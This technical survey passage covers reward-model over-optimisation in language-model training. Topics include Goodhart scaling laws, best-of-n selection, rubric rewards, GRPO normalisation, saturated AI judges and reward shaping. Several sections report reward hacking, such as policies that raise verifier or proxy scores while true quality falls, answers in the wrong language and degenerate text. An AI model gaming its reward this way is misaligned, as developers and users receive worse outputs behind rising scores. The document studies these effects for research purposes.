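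*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a more general result about the usual training objective. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) If the reward's errors are independent of true quality and "light-tailed", meaning that very large ones are extremely rare, the best policy under a KL penalty improves true quality, and a weaker penalty allows a larger improvement. If the errors are "heavy-tailed", a policy can reach an arbitrarily high score while true quality stays about the same. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it grows only with the logarithm of the rarity of the answers the policy favors, while the errors in their scores can grow much faster.

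Real reward models seem to have some of this trouble. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) used problems with known answers and scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Correct responses had higher scores on average, but the scores of incorrect ones were often more spread out. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct responses, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for incorrect ones. An incorrect response is then 17 times as likely as a correct one to score above 4. In some of the paper's settings, accuracy did not rise steadily as the number of candidates grew.

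### Curves that rise and then fall

Researchers saw the decline in human judgments before they measured it precisely. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports an experiment in which paid labellers compared reference summaries of Reddit posts with summaries from several models, each trained with a different KL penalty. Models that had moved a little way from their starting point wrote better summaries, but those that had moved further wrote worse ones, and eventually the reward model's predictions ran opposite to the labellers' preferences.

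Mapping such a curve takes many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with another reward model. They treated the score from this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. They trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised answers against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

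They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 for 100 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. Two formulas, with constants α and β fitted to the data, described the gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

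(This β is not the strength of the KL penalty.) In both cases the gold score rises, peaks and then falls. With best-of-n, it peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to its starting value at twice that distance. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score would peak at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. With the best of 22,000, it would have dropped to 0.75. With reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then declines more gradually.

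Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000. They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, such as answers so long that extra length no longer helps.

Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies predicted preferences barely better than chance. A better starting model gained less from the same proxy, as the selection formula would suggest, with the 6-billion-parameter policy improving less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one. However, both peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between their proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

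Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not raise peak true quality. Training settled earlier on the same curve, much as if it had been stopped sooner, though Gao and colleagues say this result may depend on their training settings.

The decline doesn't require a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation and related methods train the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three such methods on summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, and found the same rise and fall in quality. Models allowed to move furthest from their starting point often did best after only a quarter of the training data. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a formula like the one for best-of-n fitted them about equally well, so the exact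 shape of the decline is uncertain.

### How much improvement the data can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the outcome. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers are suitable for any given request. A developer has M comparisons and a KL budget K, which is the furthest the policy may move from its starting point. The gain over the starting policy then cannot exceed

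gain ≤ σ × √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The gain is therefore limited by whichever is smaller, the budget or the logarithm of the amount of data.

The limit from the budget reflects how rare excellent answers are. Under the starting policy, answers at least z standard deviations above average turn up with a frequency of very roughly e^(−z²/2). To give them routinely, the policy must multiply their probability by about e^(z²/2), which requires a KL divergence of about z²/2. A budget of 2 therefore allows answers about two standard deviations above average, and a budget of 8 allows four. The formal proof starts from a standard inequality which implies that, for any positive number t,

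t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ, the value that makes the limit tightest, gives a gain of at most σ√(2K).

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit a given request. In this model the comparisons give no information about any other answer, so the expected quality of the rest is only average. The policy can therefore do no better than the best of those 2pM or so. The expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N), which gives the limit. Moving further from the starting policy doesn't help, because the comparisons don't show which of the other answers are better.

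A developer can get close to this ceiling by comparing every pair among √(2M) answers, which takes about M comparisons and reveals their full ranking. The policy can then choose the best of p√(2M) suitable answers instead of 2pM. Because the limit depends on the logarithm of that number, the result falls short of the ceiling by at most a factor of about √2 when M is large. Bradley–Terry noise in the labels does not change the form of the law. The noise averages out if the developer ranks each answer by the share of its comparisons that it wins.

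On this account, a larger budget adds nothing once K passes roughly log(pM). More preference data raises the plateau, but extremely slowly. Doubling √(log M) from its value at 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. The plateau's height is also proportional to σ, so if the starting model's answers are nearly all equally good, neither more data nor a larger budget would help much.

Even the best use of the data can't exceed the plateau, and a real system may fall below it. To show that the plateau is nearly attainable, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy that scores each answer at its expected quality given the comparisons. A policy's expected true quality then equals its expected score, so raising one raises the other. In the earlier selection example, the ideal proxy's score would be k × S instead of S. A trained network doesn't necessarily discount uncertain scores like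 this, so optimizing against it past the plateau can make the answers worse.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They made 300 comparisons for each of up to 1,000 requests, so M ranged from 600 to 300,000. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new requests and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy could reach with any number of candidates.

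For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks across ten training runs of different sizes. A line in log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, while lines in √M and M accounted for 80.3% and 57.1%. Log M fit slightly better than √(log M) when a third of the labels were wrong, but √(log M) had a clearer advantage for larger proxies trained on clean labels. The evidence that returns diminish sharply is therefore much stronger than the evidence for √(log M) specifically.

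The experiment also differs from the theory in how it adds data. Each increase in M added new requests, with the number of comparisons per request held fixed, so the result may mainly reflect the value of covering more subjects. None of the test requests appeared in training, so the proxies had to generalise, which the theory represents only loosely through p. The researchers located each peak using the gold score, which a developer relying on a proxy would not have. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human preferences or with a model that is actually trained.

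### Errors among the best answers

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses which of a reward model's errors do the most damage under the usual training objective. It measures an answer's quality by its rank among the starting model's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The reward model gives an answer of true rank r a score f(r). These scores may put the answers in a different order, but they must still be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

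Since the best policy weights answers by exp(score/β), and the scores are spread in the same way whatever f is, the KL divergence depends only on β. This makes it possible to compare accurate and inaccurate proxies at equal divergence. The theorem then gives the average true rank of the policy's answers:

average true rank = ∫ f⁻¹(u) × e^(u/β) du / ( β × (e^(1/β) − 1) ), with u running from 0 to 1

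Here u is a score and f⁻¹(u) is the true rank of the answer with that score. The average rank equals the win rate, which is the chance that one of the policy's answers beats a random answer from the starting model.

The outcome depends almost entirely on the weight e^(u/β), which grows exponentially with the score. When β is 0.1, the highest-scoring answer has about 22,000 times the weight of the lowest, and the top tenth of scores receives 63% of the weight. Errors in scoring poor answers do little harm as long as their scores stay low, because the policy almost never gives those answers.

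The table shows the win rates that the formula gives for three proxies. One ranks every answer correctly, one reverses the order within the worse half, and one reverses it within the better half.

| β | KL divergence | Correct ranking | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 98% | 98% | 52% |

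Reversing the proxy's ranking of the worse half of answers makes almost no difference, but reversing its ranking of the better half makes the win rate peak and then fall towards 50%, where the policy is no better than the starting model. If the proxy instead tied all the answers in the better half for the top score, the win rate would rise to 75% and level off, because the policy would end up choosing among them as the starting model does.

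Zhang and colleagues conclude that ranking the best answers accurately is enough. In their calculations, a proxy that correctly ranks only the top 10% comes close to the best possible win rate at a moderate KL divergence.

There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to work that is already very good. First, ranks don't show how large the differences in quality are. If nearly all the answers are excellent, moving from the middle of the ranking to the top may be an improvement that no user would notice. Second, the theorem assumes that the score depends only on quality, so equally good answers must get equal scores. It therefore leaves out errors that arise when raters can't tell which of two answers is better and choose based on some irrelevant feature.

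### Rubric rewards

Zhang and colleagues apply their result to rubrics, which are lists of yes/no criteria written for each request. A language model called the verifier checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, a rubric score has a maximum, so two excellent answers can easily tie. In one example from the paper, a medical question describes a girl with a dangerous blood clot behind the eye. Two answers made the right diagnosis and called it an emergency, and both scored 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 then compared the answers and revised the rubric. The new version included a requirement to mention the urgent scan needed to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer did. The scores became 25 and 22 out of 27. In this case, a doctor would probably agree with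 the distinction the new rubric made.

The theorem suggests that such revisions should help most when they separate answers that are already excellent. To test this, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 refine rubrics by comparing pairs of "good" answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite or pairs of "great" answers from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also tried repeated refinement with four pairs of great answers from one model or from a mixture of 16 models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each set of rubrics and compared its answers with those of a stronger version of the same model. For health questions, they also report scores on HealthBench, a test with criteria written by physicians.

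| Rubrics used in training | Win rate, health | HealthBench score | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial version | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% |
| Refined on one good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% |
| Refined on one great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% |
| Refined on four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% |
| Refined on four great pairs from varied models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% |

The comparison between one good pair and one great pair is the cleanest test, and the great pair did better on every measure. With 1,000 health questions, the difference in win rate is about twice its standard error. The larger gains from four pairs are harder to interpret because some of the improvement may come from revising the rubric more often. The researchers did not test four good pairs, which would have helped separate the two effects.

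Even the refined rubrics had trouble ranking strong answers. On pairs of strong answers, the initial rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time, and the best refined version agreed 49.2% of the time. Ties counted as errors, so these rates are not necessarily worse than guessing. On pairs of weaker answers, the same two sets agreed with GPT-4.1 66.2% and 68.9% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the final answers, so that disagreement between writer and judge could not affect the comparison. The win rates therefore show how well the trained model satisfied GPT-4.1, but the HealthBench scores suggest that some of the improvement was real. Another of their experiments shows why that check is needed. When they trained an ordinary reward model on GPT-4.1's preferences, adding answers from a stronger model to the reward model's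 training data raised the resulting policy's win rate from 26.8% to 30.7%, while its HealthBench score stayed at 0.30.

Better rubrics delayed over-optimisation but didn't prevent it. In longer training runs, models trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then got worse quickly. Models trained on rubrics refined repeatedly on great and varied answers declined much later.

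A later paper, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), followed the decline more closely. The researchers trained a model on medical rubrics, using a cheap verifier to grade its answers, and tested the model every 20 steps on HealthBench's harder questions. The verifier and a stronger judge model from another company both graded the test answers. The score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the verifier's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score dropped from 67.5% to about 46%.

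*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the stronger judge's own biases don't explain a decline like this. It treats a judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias that depends on the answer, and random noise. If the bias stays the same throughout training, it moves the judge's whole curve up or down, so it can't make that curve fall while the other judge's curve rises. Yang and colleagues accept that the judge's errors might change as the answers change. They reduced the damage by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the model could not rely on any single criterion. On science questions, this limited the final drop to between 16 and 18 points but hardly changed the peak.

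A better verifier also helps. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with a weak or a strong verifier and used a panel of three leading models to check the results. With the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score soon levelled off. Among the medical criteria this verifier newly marked as met, the share that all three panel models rejected grew from 39% to 65%. With the strong verifier, that share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the panel's score kept rising along with the training reward.

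But the strong verifier could only apply the rubric it was given. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of requests when it judged with the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without them. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. The rubrics gave about 90% of their weight to things an answer should include and less than 9% to errors it should avoid.

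### What stood in for people

These results differ in shape, and also in what counted as true quality.

| Work | What measured true quality | What happened with more optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Paid labellers | Rose, then fell |
| *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* | Known correct answers | Did not always rise steadily |
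| Gao and colleagues | A larger reward model | Rose, then fell |
| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-4 | Rose, then fell |
| Zhang and colleagues, best rubrics | GPT-4.1 and HealthBench | Rose, then fell late in training |
| Yang and colleagues | A stronger model | Rose, then fell |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, weak verifier | Three leading models | Rose, then levelled off |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, strong verifier | Three leading models, using the rubric | Kept rising |

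The table omits the plateau that Aouad and colleagues derive because it is a limit on what any policy could achieve, rather than a description of how a particular policy behaves. Decline is the most common of the observed results. Even the weak verifier's plateau looks less stable on another test, since the same medical model peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

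Most of these studies used a model as the judge, and that choice can affect whether a decline appears. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) optimised language models against three sources of preferences. The models' win rates rose and then fell with human raters, and also with a varied group of simulated raters whose choices included deliberate random errors. When a single GPT-4 prompt both supplied the preferences and judged the results, no decline appeared, and choosing the best of 1,024 answers scored far higher than it did with human raters.

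That GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of three human raters 68% of the time, slightly more often than another human did (66%). But it was much more consistent than people are, and *AlpacaFarm* suggests that people's inconsistency makes the reward models trained on their choices worse. A judge can therefore match people well on individual pairs and still mislead us about how far optimisation can safely go. Inconsistency can't be the only cause of the decline, though, because the gold model used by Gao and colleagues was perfectly consistent and its score still fell.

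A synthetic judge can also be biased. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers, according to one small proxy, was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in and damages vehicles, and its gold score was 0.55. By gold score, the search had recovered and found a better answer than "A sponge", but most people would disagree. The fitted curves average over many requests, which smooths out erratic individual scores but does not remove a consistent bias in the gold model.

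For work that is already very good, the most important difference is that a gold model has no perceptual threshold. It can measure a change of 0.02 as easily as one of 2, so people may see no difference in the work when its score rises or falls slightly. People did notice losses in the two studies with human raters, but those studies began with models that had plenty of visible room to improve. In *AlpacaFarm*, people preferred the starting model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model only 44% of the time, and the best training raised this to 55%. For a model whose answers are nearly all excellent, the selection formula is probably a better guide. It predicts that the reward model's score will keep rising, that very little of the rise will be true quality, and that any large, rare errors in the reward model will have more influence on which answer wins.

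## What training does when the reward stops rising

As a model improves, the scores of its answers often bunch near the top of the scale. The effect of further training then depends on whether the scores tie exactly and on how the algorithm treats small differences between them.

Under the usual objective, with its KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting odds between two answers by exp(gap/β), where gap is the difference in their rewards and β is the strength of the penalty. If one answer scores 0.01 higher, the factor is 2.7 when β is 0.01 and 1.1 when β is 0.1. An exact tie leaves the starting odds unchanged. If noise in training shifts the odds between tied answers, the penalty pulls them back.

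The formula describes where training would end up, but not how long it would take to get there. That time can matter more in practice, because developers usually stop after a few passes through the data.

### Why nearly equal scores slow training down

Suppose a model can give only two answers, and gives the better one with probability p. Training adjusts the logarithm of the odds between them, and without a penalty the slope of the expected reward is

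slope = p × (1 − p) × gap

When p is 50%, a gap of 1 gives a slope of 0.25 and a gap of 0.01 gives a slope of 0.0025, so each training step in the second case points in the same direction but is a hundred times shorter.

With more answers, the spread of the scores takes the place of the gap. Reward variance is the average squared distance between an answer's reward and the average reward, over the answers that the model actually gives. In a simple model with one adjustable number per answer, the slope for answer y is π(y) × (r(y) − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward. Since no probability exceeds 1,

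(length of the gradient)² = sum of π(y)² × (r(y) − r̄)² ≤ sum of π(y) × (r(y) − r̄)² = reward variance

The gradient's length therefore can't exceed the standard deviation of the rewards. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves a similar result for real language models. The gradient for a request almost vanishes when the rewards for the model's answers have a small standard deviation. This happens whether the average reward is close to the best possible or far below it, so a model can get stuck on uniformly bad answers as well as good ones.

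*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to show that a perfectly accurate reward model can still make training very slow. Accuracy here is the share of pairs the reward model orders correctly, so it depends only on the ranking, while reward variance depends on how far apart the scores are. A reward model could rank every answer correctly but score all the likely ones between 0.990 and 0.991.

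Their first theorem says that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower limit on the time is ten times larger. The proof shows that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small as well as the gradient, so the objective is nearly flat in every direction around the starting policy. A small initial gradient alone would not prove the limit, because the gradient might grow quickly once training began.

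A second theorem, for the simple kind of model with one number per answer, shows that a less accurate reward model can train it faster. Training can take arbitrarily long with a reward model that ranks every answer correctly but gives the likely ones nearly equal scores, while a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrong but scores one good answer much higher than the rest leads training to that answer quickly. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always best for it.

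To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used a large reward model as the source of true scores and trained five smaller reward models on its preferences. The five differed in how many of their training comparisons involved answers from the language model they would later be used to train. The researchers also made a version of the true scores that kept the ranking but moved the scores closer together. They put all the scores on a common scale, because multiplying every reward by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold without making the reward model any better at telling answers apart.

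| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, all comparisons from the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Reward model, half from its own answers | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Reward model, none from its own answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True score | 0.256 | 100% |
| True score, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |

They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on each reward. Training on the squeezed score raised the true score much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models even raised the true score more than training on the true score did. After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in the score used for training and 0.83 with the rise in the true score. Accuracy on the model's own answers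 had a correlation of −0.28 with the rise in the true score. This doesn't mean accuracy is harmful, because the comparison covered only six reward models, and one was the squeezed score, which was built to be accurate and flat. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the rise in the true score, at 0.94.

The imperfect reward models lost their advantage with longer training. The true score levelled off sooner with these models and sometimes fell, which is the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues had described.

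Reward variance also depends on the model being trained, so a reward model that gives a weak model's answers clearly different scores may score a stronger model's answers almost the same. In a further experiment with four public reward models, the most effective one for training differed from one language model to another. Training can therefore slow down because the model has improved, even though the reward model is unchanged and better answers still exist.

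### Training on relative scores

That slowdown assumes that a small gap produces a small update. A popular algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes the connection. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for training a language model on mathematics. The model writes a group of answers to each request, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

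advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The advantage determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of an answer. Dividing by the standard deviation puts every group on the same scale, however large or small the gaps between its rewards.

| Rewards in the group | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 0.990, 0.990, 0.990, 0.994 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
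| 0.990, 0.990, 0.990, 0.990 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the second group, the best answer leads by only 0.004, which could easily be too small a difference for people to notice, but it pushes the model as hard as the lead of 0.4 in the first group. The third group doesn't push the model at all. Programmers usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the change between these two cases more gradual. With a constant of 0.0001, the lead of 0.004 would still get an advantage of 1.64, while a lead of 0.00004 would get 0.26.

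With rewards of only 1 and 0, as when a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem, the size of the update has an exact formula. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that if k of the G answers in a group are correct, then

update = σ × (average direction of the correct answers − average direction of the incorrect ones), where σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

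An answer's "direction" is the change in the parameters that would make that answer more likely. The standard deviation of the rewards is σ, so the update is largest when half the answers are right and zero when all are right.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects that the division gives some questions more weight than others, and proposes leaving it out. The resulting method, Dr. GRPO, makes updates proportional to σ² instead of σ. For a group of eight with seven correct answers, the GRPO update is 66% as large as for an even split, while the Dr. GRPO update is 44% as large. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, attributes the problem to GRPO giving the most weight to nearly decided questions. That is true of the single wrong answer in such a group, which gets an advantage of −2.65. But the formula shows that the whole update is still largest for an even split, so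 the division only makes updates shrink more slowly as the split becomes less even.

The effect on nearly perfect work is still considerable. With very large groups, GRPO in effect maximises 2 × arcsin(√p) instead of the success rate p. Going from 99% to 100% adds 0.20 to that quantity, ten times the 0.02 added by going from 50% to 51%.

But real groups are small, and a model that is nearly always right seldom produces a wrong answer to learn from. At a success rate of 95%, all eight answers in a group are correct 66% of the time, and at 99%, 92% of the time. Bay and Yearick estimate that on a set of 215,608 math problems with recorded success rates, 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong. The DAPO variant discards such groups and draws others, so that computing time goes to questions the model sometimes gets wrong.

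Extra weight on nearly solved problems makes sense when the checker is reliable, because the remaining failures are real errors. With a learned preference score, the remaining differences may be noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* treats each reward as true quality plus noise. Suppose the scores for one request have a standard deviation of 0.5, mostly from quality, and those for another have a standard deviation of 0.02, mostly from noise. The first request's score gaps would normally count about 25 times as much, but dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference, so noise from the second request affects training as much as quality from the first.

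*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also tests this with an 8-billion-parameter model and a Bradley–Terry reward model. Removing the division raised the trained model's length-adjusted win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on a general test and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing. It made little difference on mathematics with exact right-or-wrong rewards. An AI judge decided the win rates, but the pattern fits the noise argument.

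### Near-ties between images

Image generators often draw eight similar pictures for the same request. The reward model gives them almost the same score, and the division turns these trivial gaps into full-sized updates. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an "illusory advantage" in *Pref-GRPO*. When they trained the generator FLUX.1-dev on the preference score HPSv2, the score kept rising but the pictures became badly over-saturated around step 160. Training on another score, UnifiedReward, made the pictures unnaturally dark, but more slowly. HPSv2's scores within each group were closer together than UnifiedReward's, which fits the explanation, though the two scores differ in other ways too.

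To fix this, they replace each picture's score with its win rate, the share of the other pictures in the group that it beats. To separate the effect of this change from the choice of reward model, they also computed win rates from the UnifiedReward scores. This reduced the drift towards darkness and raised accuracy in following instructions from 63.6 to 64.3 out of 100. Win rates from a separate model built to compare pairs of pictures raised it to 69.5.

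It is less clear that win rates solve the problem that Wang and colleagues describe. Four pictures that score 0.990, 0.991, 0.992 and 0.993 have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the same as four that score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so a trivial difference in score still produces a full-sized update. Win rates do limit the effect of an outlier. In a group of eight, a single picture with an unusual raw score can have an advantage of up to 2.65, but if the win rates come from a strict ranking, no advantage exceeds 1.53. This limit may account for part of the improvement.

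*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) suggests the more direct approach of leaving out requests whose rewards vary little. Training would then treat near-ties as ties. This would set a threshold below which training doesn't push the model to improve, and a developer could place it near the limit of what people notice or anywhere else.

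### Saturated scores in machine translation

Exact ties are common when an AI judge gives marks on a fixed scale. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured this in machine translation. Two AI models marked translations from seven test sets, first one at a time and then with all the candidates for a sentence side by side.

| Judge | Top marks, judged singly | Top marks, judged together |
|---|---|---|
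| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28–64% | 22–40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19–47% | 3–13% |

Each range covers the seven test sets. If 64% of translations earned top marks at random, all four translations in a group would earn them 17% of the time, and GRPO would get no training signal from that group. Such ties are probably more common in practice, because translations of an easy sentence tend to all earn top marks.

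People could see many of the hidden differences. On a set of idioms, slang and technical terms, Yang and colleagues paired an expert's translation with the best of four attempts by a weaker system. Gemini scored the expert's version higher in 51% of pairs when it judged each translation alone, and in 89% when it saw both. Ties counted as mistakes, so many of the failures may have been pairs with equal scores. Randomly picked translations often had similar ratings from people too, near the top of the scale, so for the tests based on human ratings the researchers included the highest- and lowest-rated translations in each group.

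The researchers then trained two judges, one that scores each translation separately and one, called GRRM, that ranks a group of translations by comparing them. They used each judge to train the same translation model. The reward rose quickly and leveled off near its ceiling with the first judge, but rose more slowly and stayed below the ceiling with GRRM.

The reward stopped rising while the translations could still be improved. A separate AI judge scored translations from English into seven other European languages at 65.7 out of 100 before training and 8.2 after training with the single-translation judge. After that training, the model often answered in English, whichever language the user had asked for, and its reward did not reflect the error. Training with GRRM raised the score to 83.9. On translation from Chinese into English, where answering in English is correct, training with the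 two judges led to almost equal scores, 89.0 and 89.9.

Judging translations together also lets the standard shift as the work improves. GRRM can focus on serious errors when the translations differ widely and on small points of style when they are all good, much as listeners spread out their ratings when they hear only the best speech systems. It can score translations as equal, but any difference it finds gives training a direction, even if no reader would notice that difference. Yang and colleagues note a weakness of this approach, which is that the best of several poor translations can still earn a high score.

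### A reward designed to level off

Saturation in these judges was an accident, but a developer can also flatten a reward on purpose, so that training eases off before it reaches scores that no longer mean much. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose such a method, which they call Preference as Reward. ("Reward hacking" means raising a score by exploiting its flaws.) It replaces the raw reward r with

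shaped reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))

Here r_ref is the raw reward of the starting model's answer to the same request. The formula is the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model, so the shaped reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the starting model's. It is about 0.5 when training starts and cannot exceed 1. Raising the raw reward from r_ref to 1 point above it adds 0.23 to the shaped reward, while raising it from 5 points above to 6 adds only 0.004.

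Fu and colleagues tested the method on Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with about 33,000 training examples. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO in which a second network, the critic, learns to predict the reward. After each model had trained on the data once, another AI model compared its answers with those of the starting model, with an adjustment for length.

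| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0.1% |
| Raw reward, clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0% |
| Raw reward, rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Preference as Reward | 70.8% |

Clipping also caps the reward, but the cap rises with the running average, so the model can keep raising its reward indefinitely. That may be why clipping failed. The two successful methods in the table always give rewards between 0 and 1.

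A win rate of 0.1% means the model trained on the raw reward had broken down completely. Asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace, a model trained this way wrote of "VELCRO-ing silicon's sacred architectural realm". The experiment also used a weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.005. In a related test, the win rate improved when the researchers raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1. The table therefore compares the shaped reward with a training run that a careful developer would have restrained or stopped much earlier. Shaping mainly prevents the later collapse, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it does little for the best model reached at any point in training.

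Levelling off is not enough by itself. The researchers also tried a curve that starts slowly, climbs steeply and then saturates abruptly:

shaped reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−3 × (r − r_ref − 3)))

The model learned slowly at first, because this curve is almost flat where training begins. Its reward then saturated, and reward hacking followed anyway.

Another of their measurements suggests why. The reward model's preference probabilities matched the win rates reasonably well up to about 0.8, but beyond that they were a poor guide to quality. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a raw reward 1.4 points above the reference, where the abrupt curve gives less than 1% of its maximum reward. The curve is steepest at 3 points above the reference, where the preference probability is already 0.95. It therefore gives almost all of its reward in the range where the score was a poor guide to quality. The comparison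 is rough, since the 0.8 figure comes from averages over many requests, but it implies that a plateau protects quality only if it begins before the score becomes unreliable.

### Why shaping does less under GRPO

In a second set of experiments, on four base models, the shaped reward helped less under GRPO than under PPO. With Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate under the raw reward fell from about 68% to 52% as training continued. Under the shaped reward, it still fell, but only to about 62%. With Qwen3-4B, both rewards worked well, and the raw reward finished slightly higher, at 84% against 81%.

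Fu and colleagues suggest that the method works mainly by steadying the critic, which GRPO doesn't have. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is probably another reason, because it undoes much of the flattening. Suppose three answers are 5 points above the reference and a fourth is 6 points above. The shaped rewards are 0.993, 0.993, 0.993 and 0.998, but after GRPO standardises them, the advantages are the same as for the raw rewards. When a group has only two distinct scores, an increasing curve can't change the advantages unless it makes the two scores exactly equal.

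The shaping does have some effect in more varied groups. If four answers are 3, 4, 5 and 6 points above the reference, their raw advantages are evenly spaced from −1.34 to +1.34. The shaped rewards give −1.64, 0.04, 0.68 and 0.92, so training pushes harder against the worst answer and distinguishes less among the best. The group still produces a full-sized update, even though each answer is at least 95% likely to beat the reference, according to the reward model.

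### Stopping at the plateau

Fu and colleagues propose ending training when the shaped reward levels off. In their PPO experiments, the win rate was high around when the reward flattened and stayed high for a while afterwards. A developer could therefore stop at roughly the right moment without running repeated outside tests. During a second pass through the data, the model trained with the shaped reward kept its high win rate, while models trained with the rescaled reward, or with an average of several reward models, got worse.

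The developer has to decide when to stop training, because the algorithm may keep changing the model after the reward stops rising. The PPO program in these experiments rescales advantages across each batch of examples, so small differences in reward can still produce sizeable updates.

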